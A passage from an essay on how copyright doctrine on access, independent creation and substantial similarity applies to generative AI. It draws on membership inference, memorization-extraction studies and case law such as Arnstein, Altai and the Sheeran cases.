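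The Ninth Circuit called this speculation. According to the Instagram pages that Woodland cited, the software recommends posts based on the accounts a person follows, the posts they interact with, and each post's popularity. Woodland had not plausibly alleged that Hill followed or liked anything connected to him. Instagram has more than a billion users, and the judges held that two people both using it creates only a bare possibility that one saw the other's pictures. They warned against confusing availability with access. But they also said that recommendation software could make access easier to prove than for a work on an isolated website, if a plaintiff has the right facts about what the software showed to whom.

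Woodland also argued that twelve resemblances were more suspicious than one. The court replied that several similar works don't prove access. That seems hasty, since a dozen close matches would be much harder to explain as coincidence than one. The point didn't affect the outcome, though, because the judges found none of the pairs substantially similar.

Posting a work online is probably better evidence of access against an AI developer than it was against Hill. The software that gathers training data downloads web pages in bulk, without having to follow an artist or like a post. A post with eight likes could easily end up in a training set, unless the site blocks the software or the developer filters the post out.

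### Searching the training data, or asking for it

Some developers publish their training data, so anyone with enough computing power can search it for a work. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes a search for documents that the open model OLMo 2 had not been trained on. The researchers chose candidates meant to be new, then searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the model's released training data for runs of at least 40 words that also appeared in those candidates. They had to discard 156 of them. The search could still have missed shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases.

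Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, but plaintiffs in a lawsuit can use discovery to obtain documents and sworn answers from them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. Plaintiffs in music cases rarely have such evidence because a songwriter's listening history exists mostly in memory, whereas a company that downloads millions of books is likely to leave files and records.

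Ertan and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the company admits nothing and the judge cannot see the training data. The plaintiff would then have to prove access from the model's behaviour.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test uses statistics to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version checks how much probability the model assigns to the text, but a predictable text gets a high probability even if the model never trained on it. A better test compares that probability with the one assigned by a reference model, which should be as similar as possible but trained without the disputed text.

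The OLMo 2 study tested this method under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They used the control run as the reference model. The test covered 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, and each added document appeared only once in the training data.

In 85% of the pairs, training raised the probability of the added document more than that of its partner, so even one exposure had a measurable effect. But the size of the rise varied so much between documents that it was a poor test of whether any single one had been added. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, the test flagged only 3.8% of the added ones. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

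Those mistakes matter a lot when most candidates were never in the training data. Suppose someone tests 100,000 documents, 200 of which the developer used. The test will flag about 8 of those 200 and about 998 of the others, so more than 99% of the documents it flags will be false positives. A negative result proves even less, because the test misses about 96% of the documents that were used.

Outsiders rarely have such a good reference model. Without one, the best test in the study ranked a training document above an unseen one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ideal reference model raised that to 77%. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained reference models on more than 20 billion tokens to test models of up to 1 billion parameters. Strong tests worked on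 these models, but in practical settings they ranked the training document higher less than 70% of the time. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, so these figures may not apply to them.

Repeated text is easier to identify. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test identified 6% of scientific papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. Each level had only about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear.

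Testing a collection is also much easier than testing a single document. With the ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had trained on a collection, compared with 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the same model. This might help a publisher with hundreds of titles, but not an author with a single work.

The publisher would still need comparable books that the model was not trained on. Training the OLMo 2 model on some scientific papers made it better at predicting others, including papers outside its training data. This improvement was larger than the effect of adding a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A novelist would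 need to compare the work with novels of the same kind and period that the developer certainly did not use, and there may not be many of those.

A developer could also rewrite texts before training on them. Ertan and colleagues found that current tests become less reliable when a model learns from paraphrases, and concluded that the tests alone are not enough to settle a copyright dispute. That seems right for individual works. The tests are more useful for justifying a demand for the training data or supporting other evidence.

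### Quotations and lyric sites

A search of the training data for a book's title can find nothing even though the model was trained on much of the book. Reviews, fan pages and study guides quote passages from it, and together they may cover its most famous scenes. A single web page can hold a transcription of an entire song lyric, so a model can memorize the words even if the developer never acquired an official copy. A search for the official wording will miss some of these transcriptions.

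Liu and colleagues checked whether quotations on the web could explain the book passages they had extracted from commercial models. They searched for the passages in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or LibGen, both large collections of pirated books. This is good circumstantial evidence that the models learned the longer passages from complete books. It isn't conclusive, because the search required exact matches and the two web collections don't cover everything on the web.

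How a work entered the training data matters in deciding whether a developer downloaded a pirated book, but much less in deciding whether an output derives from the original work, since a lyric copied from a fan site is still the songwriter's lyric.

### The inverse ratio rule

Courts also had to decide whether strong evidence of access could make up for weak similarity, or the other way round. In a 1977 case against McDonald's, the Ninth Circuit held that a high degree of access justified a lower standard of proof for substantial similarity, which became known as the inverse ratio rule. The court admitted in the same opinion that it could not quantify this standard.

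The court backed away from the rule in 1987 and returned to it in the 1990s. In *Three Boys* the judges said the rule worked in only one direction, so weak access didn't mean a plaintiff needed stronger similarity. But in 2018 they said strong similarity could make up for weak access. Later that year the court amended its opinion in a case about the song "Blurred Lines" and deleted every reference to the rule.

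The Ninth Circuit abandoned the rule in 2020, in the Led Zeppelin case, and gave several reasons:

- The Copyright Act contains no such rule, and judges had never settled whether it applied to copying in fact or to substantial similarity.
- Taken to its logical end, it would make a defendant liable for a work with no similarity at all, as long as access was certain.
- Almost everything is now available on demand, so plaintiffs can often prove access by a trivial showing.
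- It gave more protection to popular works, which are easier to come across, and nothing in copyright law says that they deserve it.

Most of the other federal appeal courts that had considered the rule had already rejected it. The Ninth Circuit counted the Seventh among them, although a footnote in the Seventh Circuit's Selle opinion says that an inverse ratio "seems appropriate". The footnote concerned the opposite direction, since the judges thought Selle needed considerable similarity to make up for having almost no evidence of access. It is still unclear whether that half of the rule survives in the Ninth Circuit. Woodland tried to rely on it, but the judges said they didn't need to decide because his photographs and Hill's had little in common.

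### Access and similarity as odds

The rule makes more sense as a statement about evidence. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) calculates the probability of copying by multiplying the probability that the defendant had access by the probability that the defendant copied, given access and the similarity between the works. In a civil case the product generally has to exceed 50%, so the second probability must exceed about 53% if access is 95% certain, and about 83% if access is 60% certain. Chiba-Okabe proves that, under reasonable assumptions, stronger evidence of access never raises the similarity needed to establish copying and can lower it.

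Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, leads to the same conclusion:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid \text{similarity})}{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{similarity})} = \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{similarity} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{similarity} \mid \text{independent})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds of copying before anyone compares the works. They depend heavily on access. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the similarity is if the defendant copied than if they worked independently. The earlier calculation for Harrison and Sheeran is a special case of this formula.

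The numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Prior odds of copying | After a common similarity (ratio 5) | After a rare one (ratio 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure song, no known link to the composer | 1 to 100 | 5 to 100 (about 5%) | 10 to 1 (about 91%) |
| Client hired the composer to imitate the song | 9 to 1 | 45 to 1 (about 98%) | 9,000 to 1 (over 99.9%) |

A common similarity, such as a familiar run of notes, barely affects the first case and strengthens the second, which is already strong. A rare similarity points to copying in both. So the amount of similarity needed to prove copying depends on the other evidence, as the rule's defenders thought.

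The formula also resolves the objection about works with no similarity. If the defendant had copied, the works would probably share something, so a complete lack of similarity has a likelihood ratio far below 1. If that ratio is 1 in 1,000, even prior odds of 9 to 1 in favor of copying fall to 9 to 1,000.

But access is weaker evidence than the second row might suggest. Musicians hear thousands of songs and copy very few of them, so the odds that a songwriter copied a record they own are not 9 to 1. Once it is certain that the songwriter heard a song, further proof of access adds little, except perhaps by showing that they heard it often enough to remember it.

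In Selle's case, the lock-and-key argument amounts to prior odds of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Real evidence seldom rules out access that firmly. If two composers produced the same long and intricate piece, and one had kept it in a safe, most people would suspect that somebody had opened the safe. The Seventh Circuit's demand for separate evidence of access is therefore too strict when the similarity is extreme, though the similarity between Selle's song and the Bee Gees' was far less extreme than that.

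The same arithmetic applies to membership tests. A test that flags 3.8% of training documents and 1% of unseen ones has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, so a positive result makes little difference when the prior odds are low. For documents that appear eight times in the training data, the ratio is about 79.

Long extracted passages are much stronger evidence. In the earlier example, a model produces a 50-token passage 61% of the time. If a comparable model that was not trained on the passage gives each token a probability of 0.5, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole passage is in the hundreds of trillions, which is enough to conclude that the text was in the training data without searching it. If the passage is so formulaic that the second model gives each token 0.95, the ratio drops to about 8.

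Nobody has reliable values for most of these quantities in a songwriting case, and Chiba-Okabe acknowledges that legal scholars have long objected to treating trials as probability problems. The formula is more useful for checking whether an argument makes sense than for reaching a verdict.

It also applies only to copying in fact. Some courts required less similarity for infringement itself when the evidence of access was strong, and Chiba-Okabe finds no clear justification for that. A witness who remembers the composer buying the record doesn't change how much protected expression the two songs share. Rural lost its case even though its fictitious listings would have had an enormous likelihood ratio.

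## Could it have been written without the original?

The odds of copying depend on how often the same similarity would arise without it. In songwriting cases that estimate usually comes from a musicologist's experience, and Selle's expert had very little that was relevant. For a language model, researchers can measure the rate by training another model without the disputed work and checking whether it produces the same passage anyway, or by testing the existing model on comparable works outside its training data. Training another model comes closer to the legal question of independent creation, but it costs so much more that most extraction studies use the second method.

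### Training a model without the work

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorization of a training document *x* as the difference between two averages:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(x) \mid x \in S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M(x) \mid x \notin S\big]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, and *M*(*x*) is the share of the tokens in *x* that a model trained on *S* predicts correctly, given the real text before each one. If models trained on a document correctly predict 90% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 40%, the document scores 0.5.

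The researchers used the same shortcut that Feldman and Zhang had used for photographs. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. This still took 1,200 training runs, and each model had only about 112 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 70B has more than 600 times as many.

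Odd-looking text got the highest scores. A press release written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news story about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28. A notice about new stock options for Abercrombie & Fitch scored only 0.04, because the data contained nearly identical notices about other companies and a model could learn the template from those. The models went through their data 60 times, far more than large models usually do, so a commercial model would probably score lower on the same documents.

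The low score for the stock notice is correct, since the models didn't need that particular notice. But a lyric that appears on 300 websites would also score low, because models trained without one of those pages would still learn the song from the other 299. Counterfactual memorization measures how much a model depends on one document, whereas copyright protects a work. To test for independent creation, a researcher would have to leave out every copy of the work at once, including transcriptions with misheard words and long quotations in reviews.

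### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used the same comparison to limit what a model may do. They begin by quoting the passage from *Feist* about the two poets, and then argue that if a model writes much as it would have without training on a work, any resemblance to that work is probably a coincidence.

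For each copyrighted work *C* in the training data, they assume a "safe" model that had no access to *C*. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \times \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

The limit *k* is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the maximum probability the model can give an output. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, so it covers the chance of producing anything substantially similar to *C*. Suppose the safe model has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of producing a 50-token passage. If *k* is 10, the real model's chance is at most about one in a trillion.

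The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio that measures evidence of copying, so the earlier examples convert into bits. The model that produced a 50-token passage 61% of the time exceeded a comparison model that gave each token a 50% chance by about 49 bits. When the passage was so formulaic that the comparison model gave each token a 95% chance, the excess was only 3 bits. A limit of 10 bits would rule out the first passage and allow the formulaic one, which fits copyright reasonably well, since two writers can easily arrive at the same formulaic sentence. Someone still has to choose the limit, *k*, and Vyas and colleagues accept that the right value would differ between, say, poems and images.

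The definition also handles text in the prompt sensibly. If a user pastes in a lyric and asks for a copy, the safe model will produce one too, so the real model does not break the limit by copying it. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a copyrighted text into a word processor.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be too expensive. A developer can instead split the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. The model trained without a given work is safe for that work. The developer then combines the two models by giving every possible output the lower of their two probabilities and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one half-model outputs a Beatles lyric half the time, the other outputs a Dylan lyric half the time, and otherwise both write the same ordinary text. Each lyric has almost no chance under the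 model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model almost never outputs either lyric, and it stays within one bit of both half-models.

### Objections, and the clean room

The limit applies to each answer separately, but users can ask as many questions as they like. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can therefore reveal its entire training data word for word. In the simplest case, a contrived model answers every question with a 0 or a 1. A safe model would answer at random, so a model that always answers correctly is only twice as likely as the safe one to give the correct digit, a difference of one bit. A user can rebuild a whole stored book by asking for each of its binary digits, although the model never exceeds the limit.

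The guarantee from combining half-models also gets looser as the half-models disagree more, and it means nothing when they have no outputs in common. Cohen describes a training method that files each work under a description of its ideas. A user who asked for rhyming advice about life's journey, fear and loneliness could then receive *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* verbatim. These constructions are artificial, and Cohen says that near access-freeness may still offer useful protection in many natural settings. In an attack closer to practice, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably got a protected model to produce outputs that infringed a chosen work, although the protection they tested differed somewhat from the original algorithm.

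Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann made the most damaging legal objection, which is that a defendant who copied the plaintiff's work is liable even if another source would have supplied the same text. Suppose the training data contains a lyric in a songbook and again on a fan site. A "safe" model trained without the songbook can still recite the lyric, so a model that recites it just as readily passes the test. The guarantee therefore depends on how thoroughly duplicates are removed, and several critics doubt that anyone could remove enough of them from the amount of text that a large model needs.

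Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object more broadly that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy, and that guarantees of this kind miss its complexities. They are right that the two differ. Leaking someone's medical diagnosis violates their privacy however it is worded, but copyright does not stop a model from passing on every idea in a book. Nor can a limit on probabilities decide whether a quotation is fair use. But Vyas and colleagues themselves distinguish copyright from privacy in this way and set fair use aside, and Cohen calls the objection a straw man. A limit on how much one work can influence a model may be useful evidence in a lawsuit even if it does not settle the case.

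Cohen's own definition is based on clean-room design, an engineering practice in which a team that has never seen a product builds a compatible one from a description of what it does. Any remaining similarity is the result of independent creation. Cohen imagines training a model under the same conditions, with a work and everything derived from it removed from the data, and asks how likely a given user would be to produce something substantially similar to that work. The user is blameless if that chance is at most *β* whichever work is removed. A training method is clean if every blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most *κ*.

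This covers a user's whole session, however many prompts it includes, and accounts for what the user already knows. Someone who pastes in a lyric and asks for a copy isn't blameless, because they would have copied it in the clean room too.

Cohen then proves that differentially private training meets the definition if each copyrighted work contributes to at most one item in the training data. Differentially private training adds enough randomness that including or leaving out any one item changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of about *e*^*ε*. If the data gives access to *N* copyrighted works, the user's risk is at most roughly

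$$\kappa \approx e^{\varepsilon} \times \beta \times N$$

In Cohen's example, *ε* is 5 and *N* is 200,000, so the model could multiply a user's clean-room risk by about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, which by this formula requires a *β* of about three in a billion. Stephen King might accept a risk of only one in a billion, which requires about three in 10¹⁷. Cohen's own figures for the two writers, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are more lenient than the formula implies. Cohen guesses that a conscientious person could keep the clean-room risk somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. The guarantee might therefore barely cover the toast, but not a novel by King, and Cohen describes it as mostly of theoretical interest.

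### Testing the same model on works it never saw

Negative controls avoid retraining altogether. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn them into a formal test:

1. Choose the passages to test, along with similar passages that the model cannot have seen.
2. Measure how probable the model finds each passage, using exactly the same method for both groups.
3. Set a threshold that only a small, chosen share of the unseen passages exceed.
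4. Claim memorization only for the tested passages above that threshold.

If *r* of *N* unseen passages score at least as high as the tested one, the estimated chance of such a score without memorization is (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1). With 99 unseen passages, the estimated false-positive rate therefore can't be below 1%. The model may still have memorized a passage that scores below the threshold, in a way this method doesn't detect.

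This test used OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated afterwards. The model was given 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly, using greedy decoding.

| Length of continuation | Completed, from training data | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions therefore reflected the model's general ability to predict text. A study that tested only training data would have counted these as memorization too. At 50 tokens, the model completed only one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

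Longer passages also give better evidence of memorization, even at much lower probabilities. To keep the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, the researchers had to require a probability of 95% for a 10-token continuation, but only about nine in a million for a 50-token one. They could then attribute 2.64% of the 50-token continuations to memorization, but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

### Why 50 tokens, and when that is not enough

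The usual minimum of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, is a shortcut for this kind of test. Each additional word multiplies the number of possible passages, so the chance of an accidental match shrinks very quickly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* quotes Carlini's view that when a model produces a sufficiently large and unique passage, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it somewhere.

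Uniqueness matters as much as length. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists texts that models continued word for word even after the researchers had filtered matching text out of the training data. They include a run of December dates, the alphabet, and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. Anyone who knows the presidents and their terms could finish that list without having seen the page it came from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with 1 billion parameters, removing from the training data every exact copy of 1,000 sequences that the model had memorized. Many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

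Some researchers have concluded from results like these that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of the filtered texts probably stayed in the training data, so the models may have memorized them anyway. This is a good reply for licences, which exist in many slightly different versions, but not for calendars, which a model can continue by counting forwards. The dispute matters little to novelists, because a page of a novel can't be continued by following a simple rule.

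Quotations from public texts cause a different problem. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors, including *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a prequel that Suzanne Collins published after the model's cutoff. The prequel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had memorized, so parts of the book had very high probabilities. The researchers searched the web for such quotations and removed them before setting the threshold. Leaving them in would have raised the threshold, which would have hidden some memorization but not produced false claims of it.

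After this cleaning, no passage in the later books had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, and for one book the highest was about 10⁻²⁷. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens is an average of about 38% per token, more predictable than anything the same author wrote in the later book. By this standard, the model had memorized 53% of *The Hunger Games*, 31% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

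Some works have no good control. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so researchers can't compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with new ones by him and have to use other mysteries or English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues say that a claim based on such a loose match needs a clear qualification.

The 50-token rule can also fail because of the prompt, since a model can copy a passage of any length that the user supplies. More subtly, software can search for a short string of odd tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. One study counted this as evidence of memorization if the string was shorter than the sentence, and it found such a string for Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. Cooper and colleagues did the same on Llama 2 13B, both for Gretzky's line and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the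 model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

### The dispute over five-word matches

The claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of some books is based on matches that can be as short as five words. Liu and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of 81 books left out of that training. In one set of tests, the extra training used only novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test books were by 32 other authors. For each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, the researchers generated 100 outputs and looked for runs of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. The reported figure is the share of the book's words that fell within at least one such run.

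Cooper argues that a five-word match is far too short to show that text came from a particular book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" might come from a novel or from general knowledge of English, and nobody can tell which. The method also creates many opportunities for chance matches. For a book with 300 excerpts, it produces 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book, and a single match counts everywhere the phrase occurs in the book. The matching software also counts "don't" as two words. Cooper found that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20–51%, although no output copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

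The summaries make this worse because a model can rebuild short phrases from their words. Cooper gives the example of a summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, and a decision one night to go down to the marsh. A model might naturally write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the software would count those eight words as memorized if they were in the book. Cooper says GPT-4o was also instructed to use every sentence of the summary in order.

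Cooper mainly objects that nobody ran the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Coverage of those books would show how much of the headline figure comes from skilful guessing.

In a revised version of the paper, Liu and colleagues estimated in two ways how much coverage chance alone would produce, using pairs of unrelated books. Coverage averaged 0.9% when they compared the text of one book with the text of the other, and 11.1% when they compared the models' outputs for one book with the text of the other. When they compared outputs with the book they were written for, coverage averaged 35.2% after extra training on the same author's other books and 48.5% after extra training on Murakami's. They conclude that the scores reflect memorization rather than chance.

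The second estimate accounts for common phrases and suggests that chance matches make up roughly 11 points of the coverage, but it can't account for the summaries. A summary of *Coraline* gives no hints about the wording of *Americanah*, so comparing the model's output with *Americanah* can't show how much a summary of *Americanah* would have helped. The true baseline must be above 11%, and Cooper's test on newer books is still the way to find it.

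The ordinary version of GPT-4o, before the extra training, is a poor baseline for chance matches. It received summaries of the right books and averaged only 7.4% coverage, but it wrote florid prose of its own. The extra training taught the models to write like novelists, which would by itself produce more chance matches. Cooper points out that when Liu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on machine-written stories instead of real books, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%. The revised paper describes gains of this kind as marginal, but coverage tripling in a control condition suggests that it reflects something other than memorization.

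Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that shared more words with the original led to more copying. They found almost no correlation across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model. However, they measured copying by the longest matching run for each excerpt, while Cooper's complaint was about short runs. The result is evidence that the summaries' wording doesn't explain the long matches, but it doesn't address the coverage figure.

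The most useful addition is a breakdown by length. With Murakami's novels as the extra training, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. With the same author's books, the shares were 89.8% and 1.7%. Matches of 50 words or more therefore covered something like 3% of a book on average in the Murakami tests and less than 1% in the others. The long matches are very unevenly spread:

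| Book | Model | Coverage (five or more words) | Longest match in one output | Separate matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.1% | 452 words | 1,510 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 400 words | 147 |
| *The Client* | GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | GPT-4o | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |

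Gemini's coverage of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* is slightly lower than GPT-4o's coverage of John Grisham's *The Client*, but Gemini reproduced 400 consecutive words of Didion's book, while GPT-4o never reproduced more than 20 of Grisham's. The coverage figure for *The Client* is therefore almost no evidence that GPT-4o memorized it.

None of the objections explains the long passages, and Cooper accepts them as evidence of memorization. DeepSeek also produced about 400 consecutive words of Didion's essay on self-respect. The summary in its prompt mentioned the paper bag, the cold showers and *Wuthering Heights*, but not the sentence about Waterloo and the playing fields of Eton, or the dinners in the rain forest. DeepSeek wrote both in Didion's exact words, which it can't have taken from the summary.

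So a version of the headline claim does hold for a few books. Matches of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's outputs covered 69% of *Coraline* and about 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's outputs, they covered 42% of *Sapiens*. These figures are a better guide than 85–90%. Short matches could in principle also add up to good evidence, as Cooper says, but only after someone has measured how often they appear in books the model never saw.

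### A model that has read nearly everything

Ed Sheeran had recordings of his melody taking shape, and his opponents couldn't prove that he had heard their song. The developer of a large model usually has neither advantage. A log of token probabilities would show that each word was likely but not why, and the training data probably includes most well-known published work. Under the American rule in *Three Boys*, a defendant must prove independent creation once the plaintiff shows access and substantial similarity. It is unclear whether a developer could ever do that.

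The easiest case is a work that appeared after training ended. A model trained in 2024 can't have copied a novel written in 2026. If the model's output closely matches the novel, it's more likely that the novelist used the model.

For older works, the developer would have to show that the model would have written the passage anyway. Retraining without the work and all its copies could show this, at least for a model small enough to retrain. But as Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's objection suggests, a person who copied can't escape liability by proving that they might have produced the same thing another way. A strict judge could say that because training on the work adjusted the model's parameters, nothing similar the model writes can be independent.

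That seems too strict. Every document in the training data adjusts the parameters a little, so by this reasoning a model trained on one thriller could never independently write "he reached for his gun", even though it would have learned the phrase from thousands of others. A better test is whether training on the work measurably changed the probability of the passage. If a model trained without the work is about as likely to write the passage, a court could reasonably treat the similarity as a coincidence, much as the German judges did when Karl Götz could have taken his motif from Mozart.

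This defence would help developers less than they might hope. A model that had never seen Didion's essay would have almost no chance of writing 400 consecutive words of it, so the defence rightly fails for long, distinctive passages. It succeeds for short, predictable ones, where the copyright claim is often already weak. It would matter most for passages in between, such as a hook of a few notes or a short line of a chorus, but negative controls produce the most false positives on short passages.

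A developer could prepare for such disputes by training two models, each on a different half of the data, as Vyas and colleagues propose. This should take very roughly as much compute as training one model on all of it, and the same pair would provide a comparison for every work. For any disputed passage, an expert could check how likely it was under the model that never saw the work. But every copy, quotation, translation and parody of a work would have to go into the same half, and nobody knows how to find them all for a song that is all over the web.

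## How much similarity is too much

Copying by a songwriter or a model may be lawful. In *Feist*, planted listings proved copying, but the copying did not infringe. Conversely, a composer who admits using an older song as a source can lose over a resemblance that would never have proved copying by itself. A court therefore compares the two works twice, first to decide whether the defendant copied and then to decide whether the defendant took too much.

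### The expert and the ordinary listener

American courts took this two-part approach from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter convinced that successful composers were profiting from his work, sued Cole Porter over several hits, including "Don't Fence Me In". The suit was the last of his five against the music business. Cronin finds no similarity between the two men's songs beyond an occasional short phrase. The district judge dismissed the case without a trial, but the Second Circuit thought a jury should hear it.

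Judge Jerome Frank thought experts could help with the first question by taking the music apart and comparing it on paper. The second depended on the reaction of ordinary listeners, and there he called the impressions of refined musical ears "utterly immaterial". He reasoned that copyright in a popular song protects the money the public will pay for it, so the jury should ask whether Porter took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he wrongfully took something of Arnstein's. Frank added that a court could properly keep tone-deaf people off the jury.

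Judge Clark dissented. He had played the records repeatedly without hearing what his colleagues heard, and he objected to a rule that required jurors to keep their brains "in torpor". *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) reports Mark Lemley's later argument that courts have the two methods the wrong way round. This criticism seems right, at least for music. Anyone can notice that two songs sound alike, but a juror may not know that thousands of other songs use the same four chords, and so can't tell whether the resemblance involves anything the plaintiff owns.

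Several courts still use a version of Frank's test, in which the jury considers whether an ordinary person who wasn't looking for differences would overlook them. Others have changed it. In the 1977 McDonald's case, the Ninth Circuit split the second question into two steps. The extrinsic step compares particular features of the works, such as subject matter and setting, and experts may testify about them. The intrinsic step depends on the audience's overall impression. The court meant the first step to compare ideas and the second to compare expression, but later judges turned them into an objective comparison and a subjective one.

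For software, most courts follow *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The judge describes the older program at several levels of generality, removes the elements explained by efficiency, compatibility or the public domain, and compares only what remains. In *Altai*, no similarity remained after this filtering. Lemley and Cooper note that the test varies between circuits, so courts in New York and California could apply different tests to the same chatbot output.

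### Common building blocks and thin protection

Ed Sheeran, who won the English case over "Shape of You", also faced American claims that "Thinking Out Loud" copied Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On". One claimant was a firm that buys shares of song royalties and owned a ninth of the rights to Gaye's song. It relied on two features of the song, a four-chord progression and a rhythm in which two of the chords arrive slightly ahead of the beat. The firm conceded that nobody owns the progression by itself, and didn't argue that anyone owns the rhythm. It argued that the combination was original, since under *Feist* copyright protects an original selection and arrangement of unprotected parts.

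In *Structured Asset Sales, LLC v. Sheeran* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected this claim without a trial. Sheeran's expert had found the same combination in at least two older songs, "Georgy Girl" and "Since I Lost My Baby". The firm's expert answered only that it didn't appear in the best-known recordings of those songs, and that Gaye's use of it was "unmistakable". The court also compared Sheeran's and Gaye's songs as wholes and found no resemblance between their melodies or lyrics.

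Older songs can help a defendant in two ways. In *Granite Music v. United Artists*, the publisher of "Tiny Bubbles" sued over film music that opened with the same four notes, which also occur in the Westminster Chimes. The older examples were evidence that the film composer could have come up with the phrase independently. The Second Circuit (1945) had made the same point when it called the reappearance of short musical sequences a "feeble proof of plagiarism". In Sheeran's case, the older songs showed that nobody owned the combination, so he could have used it even if he had taken it straight from Gaye. For the same reason, it didn't matter how well known the older recordings were.

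When a work consists mostly of unprotected material, its copyright is "thin", and only a very close copy infringes. Sheeran's progression differed from Gaye's in one of its four chords, which the Second Circuit gave as a further reason the claim would fail. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) places works on a scale from thin to thick. It puts ordinary product photographs and news articles near the thin end, and novels with well-developed characters near the thick end, where even a thorough rewording can infringe. The placement of news articles is reasonable for the facts in the *Times* taxi article, but it wouldn't excuse GPT-4's version, which kept most of the sentences.

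The strength of a work's protection can also change. Creative features lose protection if a whole industry adopts them as a standard, while a fictional character may gain protection as its author develops it. A character doesn't lose protection just by becoming famous.

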